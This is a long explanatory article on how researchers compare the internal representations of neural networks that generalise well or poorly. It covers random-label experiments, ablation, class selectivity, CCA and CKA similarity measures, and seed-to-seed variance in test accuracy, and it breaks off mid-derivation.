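# Comparing internal representations of well- and poorly generalising neural networks

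## What generalisation is and why networks are compared from the inside

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights a little at a time so that the network makes fewer mistakes on examples with known answers. Generalisation is the network's success on examples it was not trained on. Two networks can fit the same training examples equally well and still differ a good deal in how well they do on new ones. To find out why, some researchers train many networks, sort them by how well they generalise, and look for what differs inside them.

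### Errors, gaps and distributions

Suppose someone trains a network on 1,000 labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs. The training error is the share of those photographs that the network gets wrong, say 0%. The test error is the share it gets wrong in a separate set, say 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The population error is its error rate over the whole distribution the photographs come from, as if it were tested on endless photographs taken in the same way. Nobody can measure this directly, and the test error is only an estimate of it, so part of any difference in test error between two networks is due to chance. The generalisation gap is the difference between error on the training data and error on unseen data, here 8 percentage points.

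Low training error alone is poor evidence that a network will do well on new data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) compares two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to every past paper. The other has a worse memory but picks up patterns, and gets 90% of questions right whether they are old or new. The memoriser does better when the exam reuses old questions, but may be unable to answer new ones.

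All this assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. More photographs of cats and dogs, taken in the same way, are in-distribution data. Cartoons of cats and dogs, the textbook's example, are out-of-distribution data because they differ systematically from the training photographs. A network with a low test error on photographs may still do badly on cartoons.

### Units, layers and representations

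A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The pattern of activations that an input produces in a layer is that layer's representation of the input.

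A toy case is small enough to check by hand. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise (the "exclusive or", or XOR). Network A has two hidden units and adds up their activations:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

It represents the input (1, 0) as (1, 0), the input (0, 1) as (0, 1), and both (0, 0) and (1, 1) as (0, 0). The output is right in all four cases. So is the output of network B:

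h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

In B, however, (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a representation, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) have different ones. If the four inputs are the training set, both networks have a training error of zero. On a fifth input, (0.5, 0.5), network A outputs 0 and network B outputs 1. This disagreement can't be predicted from the training error, but it can be predicted from the hidden layers, where A uses the difference between the inputs and B uses their sum. Anyone can see this from the weights when there are only a handful, but nobody can when there are millions, so researchers have to rely on measurements.

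### The random-label experiment

Much of this work goes back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on the true labels, then trained the same architectures on a copy of the data in which they had replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They kept the same training method and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). Nothing in a picture predicts a random label, so a network can fit such labels only by memorising them, and it can do no better than guess on new pictures.

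The networks fitted the random labels anyway. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images:

| Architecture | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (small version) | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
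| AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, again without retuning. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

Training accuracy cannot explain why one Inception network generalises and the other does not, since both reach 100%. Nor can capacity, meaning the range of labellings that a network is able to fit. Both networks have the same 1,649,402 parameters and the same capacity, which is large enough to memorise the whole training set. Classical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap by limiting capacity, so it gives no useful guarantee for a network that can fit any labels. Regularisation does not provide the missing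 explanation either. Inception trained on true labels reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay and random cropping, and adding them raised it only to 89.05%.

The labels explain the difference in a sense, but the experiment doesn't show how true labels shape the weights so that the network also works on new pictures. A 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, uses the experiment to test proposed explanations. If a quantity is the same for true and random labels, it cannot be a good measure of generalisation. Passing this test is only weak evidence for an explanation, because a network that has memorised noise may differ from one that has not in many ways that don't explain why one ordinary network generalises better than another.

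(The phrase "generalization error" in these sources needs some care. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues use it for the gap between training and test error, and *Dive into Deep Learning* for the population error.)

### Why weights cannot be compared position by position

Subtracting one network's weights from another's is an unreliable way to compare them, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. In network A, the first hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with incoming weights (1, −1), and the second computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), with incoming weights (−1, 1). Swapping the two units changes the sign of every incoming weight, but the output is still the sum of the same two activations, so the function is the same for every input. Compared position by position, the two versions would look like opposites, and averaging their weights would give a network whose incoming weights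 are all zero and which always outputs 0.

Reordering the units in any hidden layer likewise leaves the network's function unchanged, as long as each unit's outgoing weights move with it. If a layer computes σ(Wx + b), where σ acts on each unit separately, and the next layer multiplies the result by V, then replacing W, b and V with PW, Pb and VPᵀ gives the same function for any reordering P. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), which credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, counts about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a three-layer network with 512 units per layer and about 10^55109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The ordering a training run arrives at depends only on the seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

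One remedy is to match the units first. Ainsworth and colleagues looked for the reordering of the second network's units that brings its activations or weights as close as possible to those of the first. After matching two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, they could move in a straight line between the two sets of weights without increasing the loss (the quantity that training reduces). So at least some of the apparent difference between separately trained networks is only in the order of their units.

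The other remedy is to use quantities that do not depend on the order of the units, such as the similarity between a layer's representations of each pair of inputs. In network A, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same representation whichever unit comes first.

This does not remove the problem entirely, because reordering units is not the only change that preserves a network's function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times larger but leaves the output the same. Adding a third hidden unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), to network A with an outgoing weight of zero also preserves the function, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) no longer share a representation, and scaling up the added unit can make it dominate the layer. For networks with one hidden layer, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized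 Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks computing exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs, and that the possible variation grows with the number of spare units until it reaches a limit.

Networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. But among all the weight settings that give the same function, those with the smallest weights have, under certain conditions, a single fixed pattern of similarities, and idle units contribute nothing to it. Weight decay pushes training towards small weights, so the representations of real networks may vary less than the mathematics allows, but experiments are needed to measure how much less. Until then, a difference in representation between two networks is weak evidence that they compute different things. A comparison therefore needs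 to include many networks and check the differences against how well the networks generalise.

### The comparison in three steps

A comparison starts with a set of networks that generalise differently. Training some networks on random labels produces such a set, but it then includes networks that nobody would use. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) that sets made this way are artificial and that conclusions from them may not carry over to typical cases. They instead trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven hyperparameters, including depth, width and learning rate, and aiming for the same training loss in each. Other researchers rank the networks they have by test error, as in an early comparison of 200 networks.

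Next comes an internal measure, a number computed from each network's activations or weights. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied one called class selectivity. For each unit they took the average activation for every class of image and computed

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest the average for all the others. A unit with an average of 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Averaging over the units of each layer, and then over layers, gives one number for the whole network, and swapping units does not affect it.

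The last step is to test whether the measure tracks generalisation. Jiang and colleagues used a rank correlation, Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller. τ is the average score over all pairs. It is 1 when the rankings by measure and by gap agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

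### Correlation, prediction and cause

A high τ is evidence that the measure correlates with generalisation in that particular set of networks. The correlation can arise simply because the measure tracks a hyperparameter that affects generalisation. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that reflects only a network's depth and is random between networks of equal depth. In their collection it would reach a τ of 0.362, because depth affects the generalisation gap. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, and averaged the results over all groups and hyperparameters. The depth measure's average is only 0.11.

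A stronger claim is that a measure predicts generalisation in new networks that were not used to choose it. Jiang and colleagues examined more than 40 measures, and the top-ranked measure in such a comparison will owe some of its rank to peculiarities of the networks tested. Even a measure that predicts generalisation in new networks need not capture what causes it. The depth measure would still work tolerably well for new networks as long as their depths varied as before, but it would be useless for networks that were all equally deep.

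The claim that a measure causes generalisation means that changing it would change how well the network does. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats this question separately from the other two, with one score for rank correlation, another for predictive power (adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in the gap that a measure accounts for) and a third for cause. Jiang and colleagues devised the third score, which is the amount of information the measure and the gap still share once the hyperparameters are known, taking the lowest value over all choices of up to two hyperparameters. A score near zero means that the hyperparameters probably explain the link. A higher score doesn't prove cause, because an unrecorded common cause could still be behind the link.

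A more direct approach is to change the measure during training and see how accuracy changes. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised class selectivity, and repeated each setting with 20 seeds. Penalising selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2% in ResNet18, an image classifier, on a dataset called Tiny ImageNet. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and cutting it to nearly zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every model they tried. So although units become selective in ordinary training, these networks classify images about as well without most of that selectivity.

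Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested two properties by penalising each separately. Both tend to accompany good generalisation, so a correlation would not have separated them. In neural collapse, a network's representations of images from one class bunch tightly around their average, and the class averages spread out evenly. Flatness means that small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. When they penalised collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bunching disappeared and accuracy stayed the same. When they penalised flatness throughout the training of a smaller ResNet, accuracy on held-out images levelled off at around 60%, compared with about 78% without the penalty.

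The result on collapse is easier to trust, since a network that generalises without collapse shows that collapse is not required, at least for that architecture and dataset. The result on flatness is less clear. Jiang and colleagues had pointed out that adding a measure to the loss can make training harder for reasons unrelated to the measure itself, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that their flatness penalty conflicts with the ordinary loss. That conflict may explain some of the fall from 78% to 60%, so the experiment does not support calling flatness "necessary".

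## First experiments: random labels, and 200 networks sorted by test error

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, one of the earliest comparisons of this kind, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) asked whether networks that generalise badly depend more heavily on individual units. They first studied networks trained on random labels, then 200 networks trained on the same images with the same true labels.

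The researchers expected that removing a random unit would be more likely to damage a network that memorises labels than one that finds a pattern behind them. A network that finds a pattern can handle many images with one rule. Memorising requires storing something about each image separately, so it should take up more of the network.

### Cumulative ablation

Ablating a unit means holding its activation at a fixed value, so that it no longer depends on the input. Morcos and colleagues used zero, which did less harm than using each unit's average activation. In convolutional networks, which slide many small filters across an image, they treated all the outputs of one filter (its feature map) as a single unit.

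In cumulative ablation, they removed more and more units in random order and measured accuracy along the way. The resulting curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at the level of guessing. They repeated this with ten random orders, since any one order may happen to remove an important unit early. They measured accuracy on the training images because a network trained on random labels does no better than guessing on new images, even when intact.

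The area under the curve summarises the curve in one number. Suppose two networks have four units each and start at 100% accuracy. As the units are removed one at a time, the first network's accuracy falls to 98%, 90%, 60% and 10%, and the second's falls to 60%, 30%, 15% and 10%. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.76 and 0.40. The first network has the larger area because it can lose more units before its accuracy drops much.

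### Networks trained on random labels

Morcos and colleagues shuffled different fractions of the labels in three datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they trained a network with two hidden layers and ablated units throughout the network. They used an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. In both, they ablated feature maps only in the last three layers.

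In all three cases, accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels than in networks trained on true ones. But the curves were not always ordered by the fraction of labels shuffled, so the area under them is only a rough guide to how much a network has memorised.

Removing units one by one could miss information that a network spreads across combinations of units, so Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all units at once, in proportion to how much each unit's activation normally varies. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels again lost accuracy sooner as the noise increased.

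Some training methods affect robustness to ablation directly. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step. With dropout of 10%, 20% or 30%, MNIST networks trained on random labels kept their accuracy until ablation reached roughly the share used in training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster than in networks trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can withstand dropout by storing just enough copies of what it has memorised. If so, a test that removes only a few units would be misleading, and accuracy has to be measured over a wider range of ablation. CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, were consistently more robust than networks trained without it.

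Random labels are a problem because they change the task. A network trained on them may have to separate two almost identical pictures of dogs and put one in the same class as a lorry. Its hidden layers would have to differ from those of an ordinary classifier even if reliance on single units had no bearing on generalisation. Testing whether the measure also separates better from worse networks on an ordinary task requires training them all on the same data.

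### The 200 networks and their learning rates

Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. The five networks with the lowest test error withstood ablation better than the five with the highest. Across all 200, networks with a larger area under the ablation curve tended to have lower test error.

The networks fell into separate clusters, with an abrupt shift in robustness between them. Morcos and colleagues thought this might reflect the limited set of solutions that training tends to find, and noted that the correlation also appeared within clusters.

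The networks differed in their learning rates as well as their seeds. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and Morcos and colleagues had varied it to get a wide enough spread of performance. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, later compared the eighth layers of the 200 networks, using a similarity score explained below. They found five groups, which corresponded to the learning rates. When they coloured the points in the original ablation plot by group, the colours matched its clusters almost perfectly.

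So the best five and the worst five probably differ in learning rate as well as test error. The learning rate could affect generalisation and robustness to ablation separately, in which case the two would be correlated without either influencing the other. The imaginary measure that tracks only a network's depth has the same problem. The correlation within clusters is better evidence, since the learning rate is roughly constant there, but Morcos and colleagues mention it only briefly.

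Learning rate can change a network's hidden layers without changing its accuracy. In *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers at seven learning rates, with ten seeds for each, and stopped every run on a given dataset at about the same test accuracy. They then measured how similar the ten networks at each learning rate were, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 with the frog class removed, average similarity differed by as much as 0.445 between learning rates, and lower rates produced more similar networks. Networks sorted by test error can therefore differ internally for reasons unrelated to how well they generalise if they were trained at different learning rates.

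Repeating the comparison with a single learning rate and 200 seeds would remove the confound. It would also remove much of the spread in test error, and more of the remaining spread would be due to chance.

### Choosing a network by ablation alone

Since the area under the ablation curve needs only training images, it might help to choose between networks without a test set. Morcos and colleagues tried two uses. One was deciding when to stop training. In an MNIST network, the area began to fall at about the point where training loss and test loss started to diverge. In a CIFAR-10 network, the area and the test loss had a Spearman correlation of −0.728 over the course of training. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, like Kendall's τ.)

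The other use was choosing hyperparameters. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). The correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. They then drew random subsets of 48 combinations and picked the one with the largest area:

| The chosen combination was among the | Using the ablation curve | Picking at random |
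| --- | --- | --- |
| best 1 of 48 | 13% | 2% |
| best 5 of 48 | 83% | 10% |
| best 10 of 48 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was 1 percentage point below that of the best available.

This result is useful for choosing a learning rate when no images can be spared for testing. It is weaker evidence about why networks generalise. The networks varied in learning rate and batch size, so the measure may have worked by detecting those settings. A wide search may also include networks that fit their training data badly. Their ablation curves start lower, which reduces the area under the curves unless one corrects for it, and their test accuracy is also low. Such networks could account for part of the 0.914, and that part would reflect how well they trained more than how well they generalise.

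### Class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues also studied units that respond to a single class, which researchers had often singled out when trying to explain what a network does. They measured class selectivity with the same index, from 0 to 1, that Leavitt and Morcos later used. The index does not measure everything a unit conveys about class. If a unit's average activation rises in equal steps from 0.1 for the first of ten classes to 1.0 for the last, it scores only 0.33, although it gives some information about every class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which counts this information, and got similar results.

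They ablated units one at a time in networks trained on true labels and recorded the effect on test loss. In the MNIST network, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss from removing it was 0.095, which is close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to increase the loss less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps increased the loss no more than removing others.

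Selectivity increases with depth in these networks, and ablation does more damage in early layers. These two trends alone would produce a negative correlation when all the layers are pooled. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found no relationship between selectivity and ablation damage in the later layers, and most of the negative correlation came from the early ones. It is therefore safer to conclude that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance than that selective units are unimportant.

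Even this conclusion depends on what ablating one unit can reveal. Leavitt and Morcos point out that if several units do the same job, removing any one of them will seem harmless. Earlier studies had disagreed. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed the result for single units, but selectivity looked beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively. Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing a selective unit lowers accuracy on particular classes and raises it on others, so overall accuracy may hardly change. Ablation also removes a unit from a network that was trained with it, so it cannot show whether a network trained from the start with less selective units would have done as well.

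This is why Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity during training. Their penalty raised the ResNet18's accuracy most, by about 2 percentage points, when it lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was the same as without any penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy from about 52% to about 25% at the strongest setting. In VGG16, another image classifier, they could cut selectivity to a fifth of its original value and lose half a percentage point of accuracy.

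The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of activations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed some selectivity rather than just moving it. Morcos and colleagues had suspected that highly selective units might be harmful. This was true of the ResNet18, but reducing selectivity did not improve the other two networks.

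### Comparing whole layers: CCA and CKA

Ablation and selectivity score each network separately. Another approach is to compare two networks directly by measuring how similar their layers are. One feeds the same inputs to both networks and records their activations in two tables, X and Y, each with a row for every input and a column for every unit, then subtracts each column's average. The tables can have different numbers of columns.

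An example shows what is at stake. Four photographs show a black cat indoors, a white cat outdoors, a black dog outdoors and a white dog indoors. Networks P, Q and R have two units each, with these activations after subtracting the averages:

| Photograph | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black cat, indoors | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| White cat, outdoors | (3, −1) | (1, −3) | (3, −1) |
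| Black dog, outdoors | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−3, −1) |
| White dog, indoors | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−3, 1) |

P responds strongly to the animal and weakly to its colour. Q responds weakly to the animal and strongly to its colour. R responds strongly to the animal and weakly to the setting. It isn't obvious whether P is more like Q or R, and the two standard measures give opposite results.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for patterns that both layers contain, however strong or weak they are. Its first step is to find a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

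ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all choices of weights a and b

CCA then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, which gives ρ₂, and repeats this until the smaller layer has no dimensions left. The simplest summary is the average of the ρs, and the CCA distance is 1 minus that average. P and Q both contain animal and colour, so both correlations and their average are 1. P and R share only the animal, so the correlations are 1 and 0 and the average is 0.5.

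Morcos, Raghu and Bengio had noticed that many of the correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. They took these to be noise, which a plain average counts as heavily as anything else. Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to patterns that account for more of the layer's activations:

similarity = Σ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

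Here hᵢ is the i-th pattern in the first layer, scaled to length 1, and zⱼ is the list of activations of that layer's unit j. In P, the animal pattern is three times as strong as the colour pattern, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The similarity of P and R rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the inputs instead of the units. For each network, one computes how similar its representations of every pair of inputs are by multiplying the activations unit by unit and adding up. In P, the two cats score 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8, while the black cat and the black dog score −8. In Q it is the other way round, since there the two black animals belong together. If K and L are the resulting grids of similarities for the two networks, then

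CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. For P and Q this is 288 / 1312, or 0.22. For P and R it is 1296 / 1312, or 0.99.

| Pair | Average CCA | Projection-weighted CCA | CKA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and Q | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| P and R | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The case for CCA is that the next layer can undo any difference in strength by adjusting its weights, so P and Q offer it the same information. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which proposed CKA for comparing networks, gives two arguments against ignoring strength. One is that training is sensitive to strength, because gradient descent learns from strong patterns first. The other is that any measure that ignores all reversible linear changes to a layer, as average CCA does, becomes useless when the layer has at least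 as many independent units as there are inputs. Weighted sums of that many units can reproduce any pattern, so the score is the same whatever the network has learned. CKA ignores only rotations, reflections (which include reorderings of units) and changes in overall scale.

Kornblith and colleagues also devised a test of these measures. If two networks differ only in their random seeds, each layer of one should most resemble the same layer of the other. Across ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, projection-weighted CCA 11.1% and average CCA as little as 1.4%. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the measures did clearly better than guessing. The test assumes that corresponding layers are the most alike, which is plausible but not certain.

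### Are generalising networks more alike?

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio used projection-weighted CCA to test whether networks that generalise resemble one another more than networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and five with random labels, which were the same for all five. The networks in each group had the same architecture but different initial weights, and all reached a training loss near zero. This gave ten pairs of generalising networks, ten pairs of memorising networks and 25 mixed pairs to compare at each layer.

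In early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar, perhaps because any image classifier needs to detect edges and other simple features. In later layers, the generalising networks were clearly more similar to one another than the memorising networks were, but the distances between them stayed well above zero, so they had not all learned the same representation. The memorising networks were about as far from one another as from the generalising networks, although they had learned the same random labels. At the output, networks within each group gave similar outputs on the training images because they had fitted the same labels. On test images, only the generalising networks did.

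Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018), a blog post about the study, offers the intuitive explanation that there are more ways to memorise a training set than to find a solution that generalises. This fits the results, but again the two groups had different tasks. True labels correspond to visible features of the images, which every network can use, whereas random labels do not. The memorising networks might therefore vary more because of their task. If so, it would not follow that, among networks trained on true labels, those that generalise better are more alike.

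Morcos, Raghu and Bengio trained groups of five networks on true labels at 13 widths, from a quarter of the standard number of filters per layer to seven times as many. As width increased, the distance between networks in a group fell from about 0.47 to about 0.28 and test accuracy rose. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96. Before training, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 across the widths, so training produced most of the effect. They suggested that similarity might predict test accuracy without a validation set. But width could be responsible for both trends, so the correlation doesn't show that more similar networks of a given width generalise better.

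An artificial reasoning task allows a more even comparison. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointer Value Retrieval*, gave networks rows of eleven digits. The first digit points to a place in the row; a 3, for example, points to the fifth digit. In the simplest version the answer is the digit at that place, and in harder versions it is the last digit of the sum of several neighbouring digits.

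On the harder versions, some training runs learned quickly and generalised well. Others took much longer to reach 100% training accuracy and then did badly on new rows. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare how two fast learners and a slow one represented the slow learner's training data. The representations of the two fast learners were more alike than those of a fast and a slow learner. This held for both a simple fully connected network trained on 300,000 examples and a newer architecture, MLP-Mixer, trained on 5 million examples of a harder version.

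Here the good and bad networks had to learn the same rule, so a change of task cannot explain the difference. But the evidence is thin, with only one pair of fast learners and one mixed pair for each architecture. It also doesn't show that there are fewer ways to generalise than to memorise, because no two slow learners were compared with each other, and they might have been as similar as the two fast ones.

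### When similarity scores mislead

All these comparisons rely on the similarity scores, and both kinds of score have failed simple tests. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to other changes. They applied this standard to BERT, a language model.

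Projection-weighted CCA was too sensitive to the random seed. Among BERT networks that differed only in their seeds, the seventh layers of two networks were further apart than the seventh layer of one network was from any other layer of the same network. If differences between seeds also dominate the score in the study of memorising networks, two memorising networks that have something in common could still appear as far apart as a memorising network and a generalising one. This objection applies less to the finding that generalising networks are closer together, because the seeds varied in both groups.

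CKA had the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues gradually removed the weakest patterns from BERT's last layer until the CKA distance from the original exceeded the distance between two seeds. By then they had removed 97% of the patterns, and a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations) had dropped from 80% to 63% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, where guessing gives 50%. Projection-weighted CCA passed its threshold after they had removed about 55% of the patterns, when the probe's accuracy was still 75%. The example above shows why CKA is less sensitive to these removals, since P and R have a CKA score of 0.99 even though their weaker patterns are entirely different.

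The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure, struck a better balance. It rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It performed close to the best measure in most of Ding and colleagues' tests.

CKA can also register a large difference where there is hardly any. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a layer and a copy of it in which some of the points, each representing one input, have moved a long way in one direction. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

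[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average of ‖x‖²] × √d

Here ρ is the share of the points in the smaller group (moved or unmoved), m is that group's average position in the original layer, and d is the effective number of dimensions the points occupy. Suppose there are 10,000 points, one per image, and one at a typical distance from the centre moves. If d is 25, CKA falls towards about 0.0005, although the other 9,999 points have not moved. The movement has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues also show that two classes can move apart in this way while the same linear boundary still separates them by the same margin.

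A low CKA between a fast and a slow learner could therefore come from a few extreme activations, and a high one could hide differences in weaker patterns that matter. Checking the activations for outliers and repeating the comparison with another measure would reduce the first risk and perhaps the second. However, different measures do not always give the same result. Heljakka and colleagues found that networks with less similar layers also differed more in their predictions when similarity was measured with a variant of CCA, but they found no such correlation with CKA.

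*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of six tests for 24 similarity measures, covering image, language and graph networks. In one test, groups of five networks are trained on labels that are entirely true, entirely random or, in some cases, partly random. A measure does well if it rates networks in the same group as more similar than networks in different groups. Using projection-weighted CCA, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio found that memorising networks are no more similar to one another than to generalising networks. They treated this as a discovery about memorisation, but by *ReSi*'s standard it would count as a failure of the measure. We cannot tell from the scores alone which interpretation is right, or which measure to trust, because nobody knows independently how similar the networks are.

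Performance is a more independent standard, and Ding and colleagues used it on 100 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed. They measured each network's accuracy on test images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as added noise or altered contrast, and took the most accurate network for each kind as the reference. They then checked whether networks whose layers were less like the reference's were also less accurate. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.06 for the Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. The corrupted images are out-of-distribution, so results on ordinary test images might differ. But Ding and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be low because the networks differed too little in accuracy for any measure to track, and this explanation would apply to ordinary images too.

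## How much of a difference in test error is chance

Many comparisons sort networks by test error. But when two networks differ only in their seeds, one may have a lower test error only because of which images happened to be in the test set. Researchers comparing their internal representations would then be trying to explain a difference that would disappear on new images.

### Dividing the test set in half

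Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the difference is chance by repeatedly training a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Jordan did 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths, measured in epochs (passes through the training images), and changed only the seed between runs of the same length.

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
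| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (untrained) | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs exceeded 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average. For most of CIFAR-10's history, the two best methods differed by less than 1 percentage point, so the result of a lucky seed could have been mistaken for a better method.

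To find out whether the best runs had produced better networks, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. A network that is really better should do well on both. After 4 epochs, the networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, this relationship had almost vanished. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. If the scores follow a normal curve, that quarter must have led by about 0.26 points on the half used to select it, so more than nine-tenths of the lead was luck.

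### Errors as coin flips

Test error varies between runs because there are many images that some runs get right and others get wrong. Of the networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 22.0% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.8% actually did. Among almost 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

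If errors are independent, there is a simple formula for how much test error should vary. Let eᵢ be 1 if a run gets image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let εᵢ be the share of runs that get it wrong. The average of eᵢ over runs is εᵢ. Since eᵢ is always 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, so the average of eᵢ² is εᵢ as well, and

Var(eᵢ) = εᵢ − εᵢ² = εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Test error is the sum of the eᵢ divided by the number of images, n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances between different images, which are zero if errors are independent. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so

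Var(test error) = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

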